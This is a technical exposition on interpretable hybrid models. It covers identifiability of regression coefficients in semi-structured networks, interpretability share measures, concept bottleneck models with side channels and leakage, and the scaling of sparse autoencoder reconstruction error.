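Functional ANOVA and purification decompose a whole model into terms. In practice, many analysts do something simpler: they add a neural network to an ordinary regression, hoping to gain the network's accuracy and still report the regression's coefficients. Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, writes the predictions of such a semi-structured model as

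$$\eta = X\beta + U\gamma$$

Each row of the table $X$ holds one observation's regression inputs, and $\beta$ holds their coefficients. The network turns its inputs into a table of learned features $U$, which its last layer combines using the weights $\gamma$. The network's inputs can be the same columns as in $X$, or something a regression can't use directly, such as an image. $X\beta$ is the glass-box part, and $U\gamma$ is the residual.

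In a plain regression, a coefficient is the amount the prediction changes when one input rises by one unit and the others stay the same. This is no longer guaranteed when $U\gamma$ is added to the sum.

### Why training leaves the coefficients arbitrary

Suppose the true relationship is $y = 2x$, and both the regression and the network receive $x$. Training may end with a coefficient of 0.3 and a network that computes $1.7x$, a coefficient of 2 and a network that outputs zero, or a coefficient of 5 and a network that computes $-3x$. As with the three forms of the hospital alert, the predictions are identical, but a reader who looks only at the coefficient will think that $x$ matters little in the first case and a great deal in the last.

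Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, describe the general problem. A flexible network can represent a linear function of its inputs plus something nonlinear, and any portion of the linear function can move into the regression without affecting the sum. (Concept-based models with a side channel have a similar ambiguity.)

This problem also arises in practice. Rügamer simulated data with known coefficients between −2.5 and 2.5 and trained semi-structured models on them without any constraint. In most settings, the typical error of the estimated coefficients was above 1.5, the average absolute size of the true coefficients. The estimates were therefore nearly useless, even though the model's predictions could be good.

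### Moving the linear part back

The repair is to regress the network's output on $X$ and move the fitted part into the glass-box part. In the example, regressing $1.7x$ on $x$ gives a slope of 1.7 with no remainder, so the glass-box coefficient becomes 0.3 + 1.7 = 2. Starting from $5x - 3x$ also gives 5 − 3 = 2.

With several inputs, the least-squares coefficients of the network's output are

$$a = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top U\gamma$$

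and the model becomes

$$\eta = X\underbrace{(\beta + a)}_{\tilde\beta} + \underbrace{(U\gamma - Xa)}_{\text{new residual}}$$

Every prediction stays the same, as in purification. The new residual is orthogonal to every column of $X$ because it is the remainder of a least-squares regression. If no column of $X$ is a linear combination of the others, only one split has this property, for much the same reason as in functional ANOVA.

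Rügamer defines the glass-box part as identified if no nonzero amount can move between it and the black-box part without changing the loss. Taken literally, this definition excludes every sum, because moving an amount from one term to the other never changes the total. The definition therefore needs a rule about what each part may contain, such as orthogonality.

Substituting $a$ into $\tilde\beta$ gives

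$$\tilde\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \eta$$

These are the coefficients from regressing the complete model's predictions on $X$. Because the original $\beta$ has dropped out, the repair gives the same answer for every split that training might have produced, and an analyst could compute $\tilde\beta$ even for a neural network that contains no regression. The corrected coefficients are only a linear summary of the whole model, even when it has a separate glass-box component.

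Rügamer, Liew and colleagues (2024), in *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks*, found an extreme case of the problem. They predicted forces at the joints of people walking, using signals from wearable sensors. Inputs and outcomes were curves over time, so each coefficient became a "weight surface", which gives the influence of the signal at one moment on the outcome at another. They paired the regression with InceptionTime, a standard deep network for time series. After training, the surfaces for a gyroscope on the shank showed no effect, because the network had absorbed almost all the linear structure. Clear patterns appeared only after the correction. For example, higher readings early in the recording went with lower values in the first half of the curve for one hip force.

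The regression could learn such patterns. Trained alone on the walking data, it scored 0.872, where 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.923 for the network alone and 0.955 for the two together. A researcher who read the uncorrected surfaces would have reported that the gyroscope had no linear effect.

### Projecting during training or afterwards

The 2021 method applies the projection during training. An "orthogonalization cell" removes the part of the network's learned features that $X$ can express linearly, so only the coefficients can capture linear effects. Rügamer and colleagues prove that this identifies the coefficients.

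Rügamer's later paper describes several difficulties that arise because the cell runs a regression within each batch of training examples. If a batch has fewer examples than $X$ has columns, the regression can fit any network output perfectly, and nothing of the network remains. The same happens with the full dataset if it has more columns than observations. The 2021 paper treats that case as a property of the method, on the grounds that identifiable coefficients are then possible only without the network. Predictions also depend on which other examples are in the batch. The error this adds shrinks as batches grow, and an analyst can avoid it by switching the cell off after training. Training also takes longer, especially with many columns.

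The 2023 method, post-hoc orthogonalization, trains the model without constraints and performs the projection once at the end. It can process the data in batches and still get the exact result for the full dataset. The projection does not reduce accuracy because it leaves the predictions unchanged.

Rügamer compared projection during training with projection afterwards on six public datasets, using additive regression models, which fit a flexible curve for each input. The two methods differed most on the Airfoil dataset. The additive model alone had a mean squared error of 120. Projection during training reduced this only to about 110 with any of the four networks he tried, because the network's contribution was almost zero. With projection afterwards, the best of the four networks reduced the error to 3.4, and that network alone reached 3.3. On two other datasets, Energy and ForestF, all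 the methods performed about equally well. In the simulations, both methods recovered the coefficients well overall, though projection during training sometimes gave larger errors.

Without the projection, it is hard to tell which coefficients need correcting. Rügamer also fitted a semi-structured model to a dataset of about 120 million US flight records from 1987 to 2008. The correction barely changed the estimated effects of most variables on delays, but it considerably changed the curves for scheduled departure and arrival times, because the network had learned a good part of those effects.

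### What the corrected coefficients leave out

The projection moves only what $X$ can express. Suppose $x$ follows a standard normal distribution and the model's output is $x^3$, all of it computed by the network. The corrected slope is

$$\tilde\beta = \frac{E[x\cdot x^3]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{E[x^4]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{3}{1} = 3$$

and the residual is $x^3 - 3x$. The number 3 is well defined, and no other straight line through the origin approximates the model better in squared error. But nothing in the model multiplies $x$ by 3. Raising $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, and raising it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 7. The claim "one more unit of $x$ adds 3" is true of the linear summary and false as an effect claim about most individual inputs.

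The slope also depends on the population, as the terms of a functional ANOVA do. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the slope for the same cube is 12. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.6. For $x^2$, the slope is 0 under any distribution symmetric around zero, and the whole effect stays in the residual. The whole effect also stays in the residual for a product $x_1x_2$ of two independent inputs that average zero, because both slopes are 0 even though the output depends on both inputs.

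An analyst can move curvature into the glass-box part by adding columns to $X$, such as the terms of a spline (a smooth curve) for each input. A column for $x^3$ moves the cube entirely into the glass-box part. Interactions remain in the residual unless they have their own columns.

Analysts usually penalise splines for being too wiggly. An ordinary projection ignores this penalty, so it removes more from the network than a smooth curve should contain. Rügamer calls this "over-orthogonalization" and proposes applying the same penalty in the projection. This gave better curves in some of his simulations, but the network's remaining output is then no longer exactly orthogonal to the glass-box part.

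The correction can make a coefficient more misleading if the network does not receive that input. For example, a model might predict rent from a flat's stated size and a photograph. The network estimates the size from the photograph, and the coefficient on stated size is zero. Since the two sizes agree in the data, the projection gives stated size a large coefficient. Yet changing the stated size while keeping the same photograph would not change the prediction. The uncorrected coefficient of zero correctly describes the effect of editing the input, while the corrected one describes how predictions differ between small and large flats. The 2021 method avoids this problem by applying its projection only when the network and the regression share inputs.

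### Measuring how much is interpretable

Analysts often report a single number for the share of a hybrid model that a reader can understand, and this share matters to users. Wang and colleagues asked 57 students to rate how easy different models were to understand. A hybrid whose black-box term made up 10% of the prediction was rated almost as easy to understand as a linear model with the same number of items. At 40%, the ratings fell, and some students called the explanation vague and less trustworthy.

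Wang and colleagues measure the share with the π-score:

$$\pi\text{-score} = \frac{R^2(\text{glass-box part})}{R^2(\text{full model})}$$

$R^2$ is the fraction of the variation in the true outcomes that a set of predictions accounts for. A π-score of 0.8 means the glass-box part alone achieves 80% of the full model's $R^2$. Because $R^2$ compares predictions with the true outcomes, the score measures how much predictive success remains without the black box, not how much of the full model's output the glass-box part reproduces.

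Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, use a measure that leaves the true outcomes out. Their model predicts loan defaults with a logistic regression and an orthogonal neural network, which add up to the log odds of default. The explained variability ratio (EVR) is

$$\text{EVR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X\beta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)}$$

Rügamer proposed the same ratio in 2023. On the data used for the projection, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances sum, so the EVR is a true share of the total variance. For the cube it is 9/15, or 60%.

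The third measure is for individual predictions. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, start with a logistic regression's probability $p_{LR}$ and add a correction $c(x)$ from boosted decision trees. They define the interpretability ratio as

$$\rho(x) = \frac{p_{LR}(x)}{p_{LR}(x) + |c(x)|}$$

They call a prediction "fully interpretable" if the ratio is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7.

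All three measures depend on how the model divides its output. The function $2x$ from earlier shows by how much:

| Split of $2x$ | π-score | Variance ratio | Per-prediction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3x + 1.7x$ | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| $2x + 0$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $5x - 3x$ | −1.25 | 6.25 | 0.63 |

The last column applies the formula for $\rho$ directly to the outputs. Medina-Olivares and colleagues avoid the problem because their orthogonality constraint allows only the middle row. The other two measures come from models without this constraint.

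Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this affects real π-scores. On a crime dataset, their hybrid left 7.7% of the variation in the outcome unexplained and had a π-score of only 0.235. Simple curves could have explained nearly as much, since a separately trained additive model left only 9.1% unexplained. The low π-score therefore doesn't show that crime rates depend mostly on complicated interactions. The curves inside the hybrid left 77.8% unexplained because the black box was fitting effects that they could have expressed. The scores varied a lot between test folds on this dataset, but the gap between 9.1% and 77.8% is too large for that variation alone to explain.

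#### A warning about the per-prediction ratio

Kanziga and colleagues point out two weaknesses of their ratio. Because it uses probabilities, a high $p_{LR}$ raises it mechanically. Swapping the labels also changes it. Suppose the regression gives an applicant a 0.90 probability of default and the trees subtract 0.05. The ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and the prediction counts as fully interpretable. If the same model instead predicts repayment for the same applicant, the regression gives 0.10 and the trees add 0.05. The ratio is then 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, and the prediction counts as ML-driven.

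On a dataset of credit card holders in Taiwan, Kanziga and colleagues found that 6.3% of predictions were fully interpretable and 65.1% were ML-driven. The default rate was 69.5% in the fully interpretable group and 12.5% in the ML-driven group. They acknowledge that the ratio's definition partly produces this pattern, so it may not mean that the riskiest cases are the easiest to explain.

The paper also applies the ratio to survey data from Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, where the model predicts who has a bank account. Predictions were ML-driven for 66% of rural respondents and 48% of urban ones. The paper attributes such gaps to greater uncertainty in the regression for disadvantaged groups. Part of the gap may come from the ratio itself, since the model predicts that far fewer rural respondents have accounts, and low probabilities tend to lower the ratio. But low probabilities can't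 be the only factor. In a group with little education and limited phone access or formal work, only 2.4% had accounts, yet the average ratio was slightly higher than in the whole sample. The model gives the trees little weight when the regression is confident, and the regression was confident that these people had no account.

In the same data, a coefficient alone can't establish how much an input contributed to a prediction, because the trees mostly used inputs that the regression already had, including country. For Kenyans with ML-driven predictions, the regression's Kenya coefficient overstated the probability of having an account, and the trees lowered it. The contribution of living in Kenya is therefore split between the regression and the trees.

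### Why a high share does not settle individual cases

Even with an identifiable split, a variance share is an average over people. Suppose the glass-box part of a credit score has a standard deviation of 1, and the residual is zero for 99% of applicants and either +2 or −2 for the rest. The residual's variance is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, so the EVR is 1/1.04, or 96%. But for one applicant in a hundred, the residual is twice the glass-box part's standard deviation and will often decide the outcome. A small residual can also reverse the decision for an applicant whose glass-box score is just below the cutoff.

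Medina-Olivares and colleagues therefore add two more measures. The decision disagreement rate is the proportion of people for whom the glass-box part alone would lead to a different decision, with a cutoff at a 50% probability of default. The counterfactual sign error rate tests the direction of each coefficient. It moves an input in the direction that should raise the risk according to its coefficient, and counts how often the full model's risk falls instead. Here are four of their eight datasets, without the fairness penalty that the method can also apply:

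| Dataset | Default rate | EVR | Decisions that differ | Sign errors for the worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 30% | 0.957 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| UK Credit | 4% | 0.749 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Taiwan Credit Default | 22% | 0.527 | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 7% | 0.399 | 3.4% | 21.5% |

The residual changed about as many decisions in South German Credit, where it accounts for 4% of the variance, as in Give Me Some Credit, where it accounts for 60%. It changed no decisions in UK Credit, but the coefficient for one input in that dataset had the wrong sign for 43% of applicants. A lender who used that coefficient to tell those applicants how to lower their risk would have given them bad advice.

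The cutoff also partly explains the low disagreement rates. When only 4% of borrowers default, hardly any get a predicted probability above 50% from any model, so the two versions agree on almost everyone even if their probabilities differ. A lender who rejects applicants above 5% might see many more disagreements. In the cube example, the glass-box part $3x$ and the full model $x^3$ always have the same sign, so they never disagree with a cutoff at 0, but with a cutoff at 1 they disagree whenever $x$ lies between 1/3 and 1, which is about 21% of the time.

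A low disagreement rate can hide a large difference in how well two models rank borrowers. On the Give Me Some Credit data, a plain logistic regression ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 67% of the time, compared with 85% for the hybrid. Few decisions at the 50% cutoff depend on the residual, but a bank that used the score to set interest rates would depend on it heavily. Medina-Olivares and colleagues conclude that identifiability is necessary but not sufficient for interpreting the coefficients.

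### Sending each case to one part or the other

Some hybrids avoid adding the two parts together. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, let a set of simple rules handle the cases that it covers and send all others to a black box. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give an example that one can paraphrase as follows:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 22, predict 1.
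2. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior crimes, predict 1.
3. Otherwise, use the black box.

Wang and Lin also describe a linear version, which predicts "yes" above an upper threshold and "no" below a lower one, and leaves the cases in between to the black box. They stress that the simple model replaces the black box on part of the data and is not meant to explain it.

For a 30-year-old with five prior crimes, the second rule is the whole reason for the prediction, and the explanation is exact because there is no residual. For a 30-year-old with one prior crime, we learn only that neither rule applied. A routed hybrid therefore explains some people's predictions completely and others' hardly at all, whereas an additive hybrid partly explains everyone's.

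Even a complete explanation of a prediction may not show how the prediction would change if the inputs changed. If the 30-year-old had three prior crimes instead of five, the case would go to the black box, and the rules don't determine what it would predict. The rules can support a claim about the effect of a change only if they cover the case both before and after it.

The usual measure for these models is transparency, the share of cases that the interpretable part handles. A transparency of 60% means that six people in ten get a full explanation, unlike an EVR of 60%, which means that everyone gets 60% of one. A model's predictions don't determine its transparency. Ferry and colleagues show four hybrids that make identical predictions but assign different regions to the interpretable part. For instance, if the black box already predicts 1 for everyone with more than three prior crimes,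 deleting the second rule lowers transparency without changing any prediction.

Transparency can also vary by chance. When Ferry and colleagues retrained two earlier methods with different random seeds, the same settings produced very different levels of transparency. With one of these methods, a user who wanted at least 50% transparency on the COMPAS data would have had to accept about 75% in half of the runs, possibly with lower accuracy. Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the user set a minimum level and then searches for the best rule list that covers at least that share of the training data.

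## Do concept interventions still work when the model has a side channel?

The hybrids so far start from inputs that already mean something to a reader, such as age or the number of prior crimes. An x-ray is a grid of pixels, and a coefficient for one pixel explains nothing. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train a network to predict concepts that people have named, and then to predict the outcome from those concepts alone:

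$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

For a knee x-ray $x$, the concepts $\hat c$ include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $\hat y$ is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set that concept to zero and recompute the severity with $f$. This concept intervention supports an effect claim, for example that the model would have predicted a milder grade without the bone spur.

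A concept bottleneck model can't use anything missing from its list of concepts. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tests this on CUB, a standard set of photographs of 200 bird species. A bottleneck with 112 attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, identified the right species 69.6% of the time, but accuracy fell to 47.9% with only 22 of those attributes. An ordinary network of similar size reached 64.8%.

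A side channel recovers the accuracy that a strict bottleneck loses. It is a vector $z$ that the network computes from the image without any labels, so the prediction becomes $\hat y = f(\hat c, z)$. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that a model with 22 bird attributes and a side channel of 500 numbers scored 73.3%, while a strict bottleneck scored 47.6%.

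But ordinary training doesn't stop $z$ from also carrying information about the named concepts. This is leakage, and it means that correcting a concept by hand may not change the prediction. Many authors use the word more broadly. For example, *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) has separate scores for unintended information about the task and about other concepts. The side channel also doesn't reliably learn the concepts missing from the list. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), an added dimension did not consistently match the missing concept across training runs, and in some runs it could leak information about the named ones.

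### A copied concept

Suppose a model predicts severe arthritis whenever it detects a bone spur. Its score is

$$\hat y = (1-w)\,\hat c + w\,s$$

where $\hat c$ is 1 if the model detects a spur and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is a side variable that copies $\hat c$ on every image. The model predicts "severe" if the score is above 0.5. Since $s=\hat c$, the score equals $\hat c$ for every $w$, so neither the accuracy nor the training loss depends on $w$.

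Now the model misses a spur, and a radiologist changes $\hat c$ from 0 to 1. The side variable stays at 0, and the score rises only to $1-w$:

| Weight $w$ on the copy | Score after the correction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Severe |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Severe |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Not severe |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Not severe |
| 1 | 0 | Not severe |

Larger side channels can weaken concept interventions further. If $n$ side variables all copy the concept, a standard penalty on squared weights pushes the model towards equal weights of $1/(n+1)$ on the concept and each copy. Correcting the concept then moves the score by about 0.05 with 20 copies and by 0.002 with 500.

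### Removing the copy

An obvious remedy is to train the side channel to be independent of the concepts. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, made an early systematic comparison of three ways to do so:

- Iterative normalization rescales and rotates the concept and side-channel values within each training batch until they are roughly uncorrelated.
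- A cross-correlation penalty adds the squared covariances between concepts and side channel to the loss.
- A mutual-information penalty uses a second network to estimate how well the concepts predict the side channel, and penalises any dependence, linear or not.

Only the last can detect every kind of copy. For example, suppose $s$ is 0 when there is no bone spur, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when there is one. Then $s$ is uncorrelated with the concept, but $s^2$ is always 1 when there is a spur and 0 when there isn't.

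Zabounidis and colleagues tested the methods on knee x-rays, on CUB and on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. They ran each model unchanged, with the correct concepts, with concepts from another random image, and with a random side channel. A model that relies on its concepts should fail when it gets the wrong ones. These are the accuracies on CUB with the full list of concepts:

| Model | Unchanged | Correct concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
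|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
| Side channel, no remedy | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Cross-correlation penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Iterative normalization | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

Without a remedy, the model identifies 75% of birds correctly even when given another bird's attributes, so it must rely mostly on the side channel. Yet supplying the correct concepts raises its accuracy from 79% to 93%. An evaluator who tested only correct concepts would conclude that interventions work well, and would see no difference between iterative normalization and the mutual-information penalty.

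On CIFAR-100, the concepts were 20 broad categories with five classes each, so the concepts alone allow at most 20% accuracy. All the models with a side channel reached 60%. When the models were given the wrong category, accuracy fell to 8% under the mutual-information penalty but stayed at 59% under the other two methods. The penalty also lowers accuracy when the concepts are unreliable. On a version of CUB with noisy attribute labels, accuracy dropped from 76% to 73% because the model had to rely on those labels.

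*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a related penalty in Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs. The model's internal state is a sum of directions for labelled concepts, directions for unlabelled concepts, and a residual, which training randomly drops so that the model relies on it less. Because the output layer is linear, each candidate token's score splits exactly into three amounts, one from each part. Raising one labelled concept while holding the rest fixed therefore shifts the score by a known amount. But the unlabelled concepts could still contain a copy of that concept's information, since the exact split doesn't rule this out and the penalty covers only linear dependence between the two groups.

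### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model uses its side channel instead of what the side channel contains. They write the existing designs as one probabilistic model:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z} p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

In the default mode, the network uses the image to infer the concepts and the side channel separately, then predicts the outcome from both. In bottleneck mode, a fixed distribution $p(z)$ replaces $p(z\mid x)$, so the image can influence the prediction only through the concepts. One can learn $p(z)$ or obtain it by averaging over the training data. When the side channel is a vector, Debot and Marra use the average vector.

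The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes make the same prediction:

$$\text{SIS} = P(y_{\text{default}} = y_{\text{bottleneck}})$$

A score of 100% means that removing the side channel never changes a decision. Unlike the variance shares for additive hybrids, the score also applies when $f$ combines its inputs in a complicated way. It needs a reasonably large test set. Debot and Marra state that a score of 60% on 1,000 examples has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

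Even a perfect SIS doesn't guarantee that corrections work. If $w=0.9$ in the copied-concept example and half of the patients have a spur, the average of $s$ is 0.5. In bottleneck mode, the score is then 0.55 with a spur and 0.45 without one. The decisions are the same as in default mode, so the SIS is 100%. But correcting a missed spur still raises the score only to 0.1. Debot and Marra's training penalty, SIS regularization, is more sensitive because it compares the probabilities of the two modes. If the score is a probability, the gap between 1 and 0.55 would increase the penalty, and training would push $w$ down.

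Debot and Marra argue that two older criteria do not measure reliance on the side channel:

- **Disentanglement.** A side channel that is independent of the concepts can still determine most predictions, using information that has no name. Conversely, a copy does no harm if $f$ ignores it. In some models the side channel only selects which logical rule to apply to the concepts, and forcing it to be independent of them can make that choice random.
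- **Completeness.** This score, from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), estimates how much of the model's information about the outcome is also present in the concepts. With $w=1$ in the copied example, it is perfect, because anyone who knows $\hat c$ also knows $s$. Yet the prediction ignores $\hat c$ entirely.

The accuracy lost to independence depends on how $f$ uses the concepts. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity faces, Debot and Marra's most accurate linear model reached 84.75% accuracy with SIS regularization and 84.94% without it. For predicting whether a person is young, the regularized model's large weights were on concepts such as grey hair, while many of the other model's largest weights were on unnamed side variables. The comparison uses the most accurate regularized model, so it does not show how much accuracy would be lost with complete independence.

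Without the side channel, linear models were very inaccurate on MNIST-Addition, where the task is to add two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits themselves. The concepts contain all the necessary information, but a linear layer can't combine them properly, much as separate main effects can't express an XOR. The side channel supplied the missing combinations. Models with a neural network for $f$ could be accurate without relying on the side channel, but they still used it when Debot and Marra trained them for accuracy alone.

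### Training on corrected concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a side channel isn't necessarily harmful, and that a model with an incomplete list of concepts needs one to be accurate. The proposed remedy adds a second loss, which measures the model's error when the true concepts replace all the predicted ones.

The copied example shows why this can work. Suppose the model misjudges bone spurs in 10% of x-rays, $s$ repeats every mistake, and the true outcome is 1 if there is a spur and 0 if not. The ordinary squared error is 0.1 for every $w$. After the bone spur values are corrected, the score is still off by $w$ in those x-rays, so the second loss is $0.1w^2$, which is smallest when $w$ is zero.

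In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, this loss made the bird model with 500 side variables respond to corrections. With the loss, an average of 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for each species were also among the strict bottleneck's five largest, compared with 2.0 without it. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random seeds also share about 4.3.

The loss covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) find in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that when a user corrects only a few, accurate corrections can make predictions worse. This could happen, for example, if the side channel has learned to compensate for mistakes in the concepts. If the model tends to miss spurs in a certain kind of image, the side channel may add 1 to the score there. The score is then 0 + 1 = 1, which is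 right, but correcting the spur concept from 0 to 1 makes it 1 + 1 = 2.

Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the loss on full corrections, the average error was lower at the end than at the start, but in 91.2% of the orders it rose above its starting value along the way. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the remaining increases were small, and the largest increase along an order fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average.

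### Letting the correction reach the side channel

All the corrections above hold the side channel fixed, as researchers can also do with the reconstruction error when they edit an SAE's latents. Marcou and colleagues update it instead. Their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model predicts a joint normal distribution over concept values $z_c$ and side-channel values $z_r$ for each image. When a user corrects a concept, the model computes what the side channel should be, given the new value. For one concept and one side variable, the expected side value becomes

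$$\mu_r + \frac{\Sigma_{rc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,(z_c^{\text{new}}-\mu_c)$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ are the original predictions, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the variance of the concept value and $\Sigma_{rc}$ its covariance with the side value. Call the fraction $b$. In the copied example, if we ignore the model's conversion of these values into yes-or-no draws, a correction of 1 now moves the score by $(1-w)+wb$. With $w=0.9$, this is 0.1 if $b=0$, 0.55 if $b=0.5$, and the full 1 if $b=1$.

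The model also includes Espinosa Zarlenga's loss on corrected concepts. Marcou and colleagues report these accuracies before any correction, on CUB with 22 of 112 attributes and on AwA2, a set of animal photographs, with 9 of 85:

| Model | CUB, 22 attributes | AwA2, 9 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint normal model without a side channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| With a side channel of 20 variables | 64.4% | 91.9% |
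| With a side channel and the loss on corrected concepts | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |

With all 22 bird attributes corrected, the full model was more than 90% accurate. A linear classifier given only the true attributes is 84.9% accurate, so the model was combining the corrections with other information from the image.

It is less clear how much the covariance contributed. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the side channel to 500 variables and left out the loss on corrected concepts, corrections barely changed the accuracy, even with the covariance. With the loss, corrections worked about as well as with 20 variables. Espinosa Zarlenga got a similar benefit from the loss with a fixed side channel. Marcou and colleagues do not report results for their model with the loss and a fixed side channel, which would separate the effect of the loss from that of the covariance.

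They also point out a limit of the method. The covariance describes how the concept and side channel vary together for a single image, given the model's uncertainty about that image. A side variable can match the concept across all images and still have no covariance with it for any single image. In that case $b$ is zero, and intervening on the concept doesn't change the copy in the side channel.

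### Evidence or cause

An update through the covariance treats the correction as evidence about the patient, so related estimates should change too. Suppose one side variable reflects the patient's age, and older patients have more bone spurs. If a radiologist points out a spur that the model missed, it may be reasonable for the model to raise its estimate of the patient's age.

The same calculation is misleading as an estimate of what the model would predict for an otherwise identical patient without the spur. Deleting the spur would also make the patient younger in the model's representation, which removing a real spur wouldn't do, so the change in the prediction would combine both effects. Covariance is symmetric, so it can't show which of two variables causes the other, or whether both have a common cause. Isolating the named concept's direct effect on the prediction requires holding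 the side channel fixed, although this can create combinations that were absent from the training data.

Neither procedure establishes what causes arthritis. Koh and colleagues stress that a concept intervention changes the model's estimate of a concept, not the concept in reality. In their example, swelling may be highly correlated with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling can improve its prediction, even if inducing swelling in the patient would not affect the disease. Marcou and colleagues cite another approach, Causal Concept Graph Models, in which corrections spread along the arrows of a causal graph. Such a graph would be hard to extend to a side channel, because nobody has established what the channel's variables stand for.

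## What is in the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder?

A model's builders can limit what a side channel carries because they design it, but nobody designs the reconstruction error of an SAE, and people who use an SAE often know only how large the error is. If the error consisted entirely of rare features, a larger dictionary would eventually find them, so the explanation would only be incomplete. Noise or the SAE's own mistakes would be harder to remove.

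### A floor under the error

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured how the error changes as the dictionary grows. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and of OpenAI's GPT-4 family, with up to 16 million latents for GPT-4 itself. For SAEs with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time, they fitted this formula to the FVU:

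$$L(n,k)=e^{-0.50+0.26\ln k-0.017\ln n-0.042\ln k\,\ln n}+e^{-1.32-0.085\ln k}$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows. The second doesn't depend on $n$, so it is a floor. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to about $1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20$:

| Latents | Fitted FVU with 32 active |
|---|---|
| 131,000 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.20 |

Halving the part above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. More active latents lower the floor only slightly, to 0.18 with 128. (The formula holds only while $k$ is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation.)

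Gao and colleagues, who had not taken the floor for granted, suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible cause. A test on random Gaussian data supports this. Shi and colleagues report that the error on such data scales as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at −0.26 and 33 million times as many at −0.04, so a noise component would look constant across any trainable range of autoencoder sizes.

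Shi and colleagues stress that the floor is an extrapolation. It can't be a strict limit for every dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one latent for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly using a single active latent, though it would be useless as an explanation. The fitted floor therefore describes what this kind of training achieves at practical sizes.

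### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues investigated what error remains when larger dictionaries stop helping. They studied 329 public SAEs from two collections: Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama Scope SAEs keep the 50 largest latents. The Gemma Scope SAEs are JumpReLU SAEs, which keep a latent only if it exceeds a learned threshold, so the number of active latents varies between tokens.

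The activations came from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a large public text collection. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and scored the regressions on the rest.

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, $\|\text{SaeError}(x)\|^2$, from a weighted sum of the entries of the activation $x$. The paper gives an $R^2$ between 70% and 95% for all its SAEs, but it also describes lower values in the first few and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse. In the first few layers, the identity of the token was a better predictor than the activation.

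The second regression predicts the whole error vector. The predicted part is the linear error, and what the regression misses is the nonlinear error:

$$\text{SaeError}(x)=\underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear}}+\underbrace{\text{SaeError}(x)-Bx}_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

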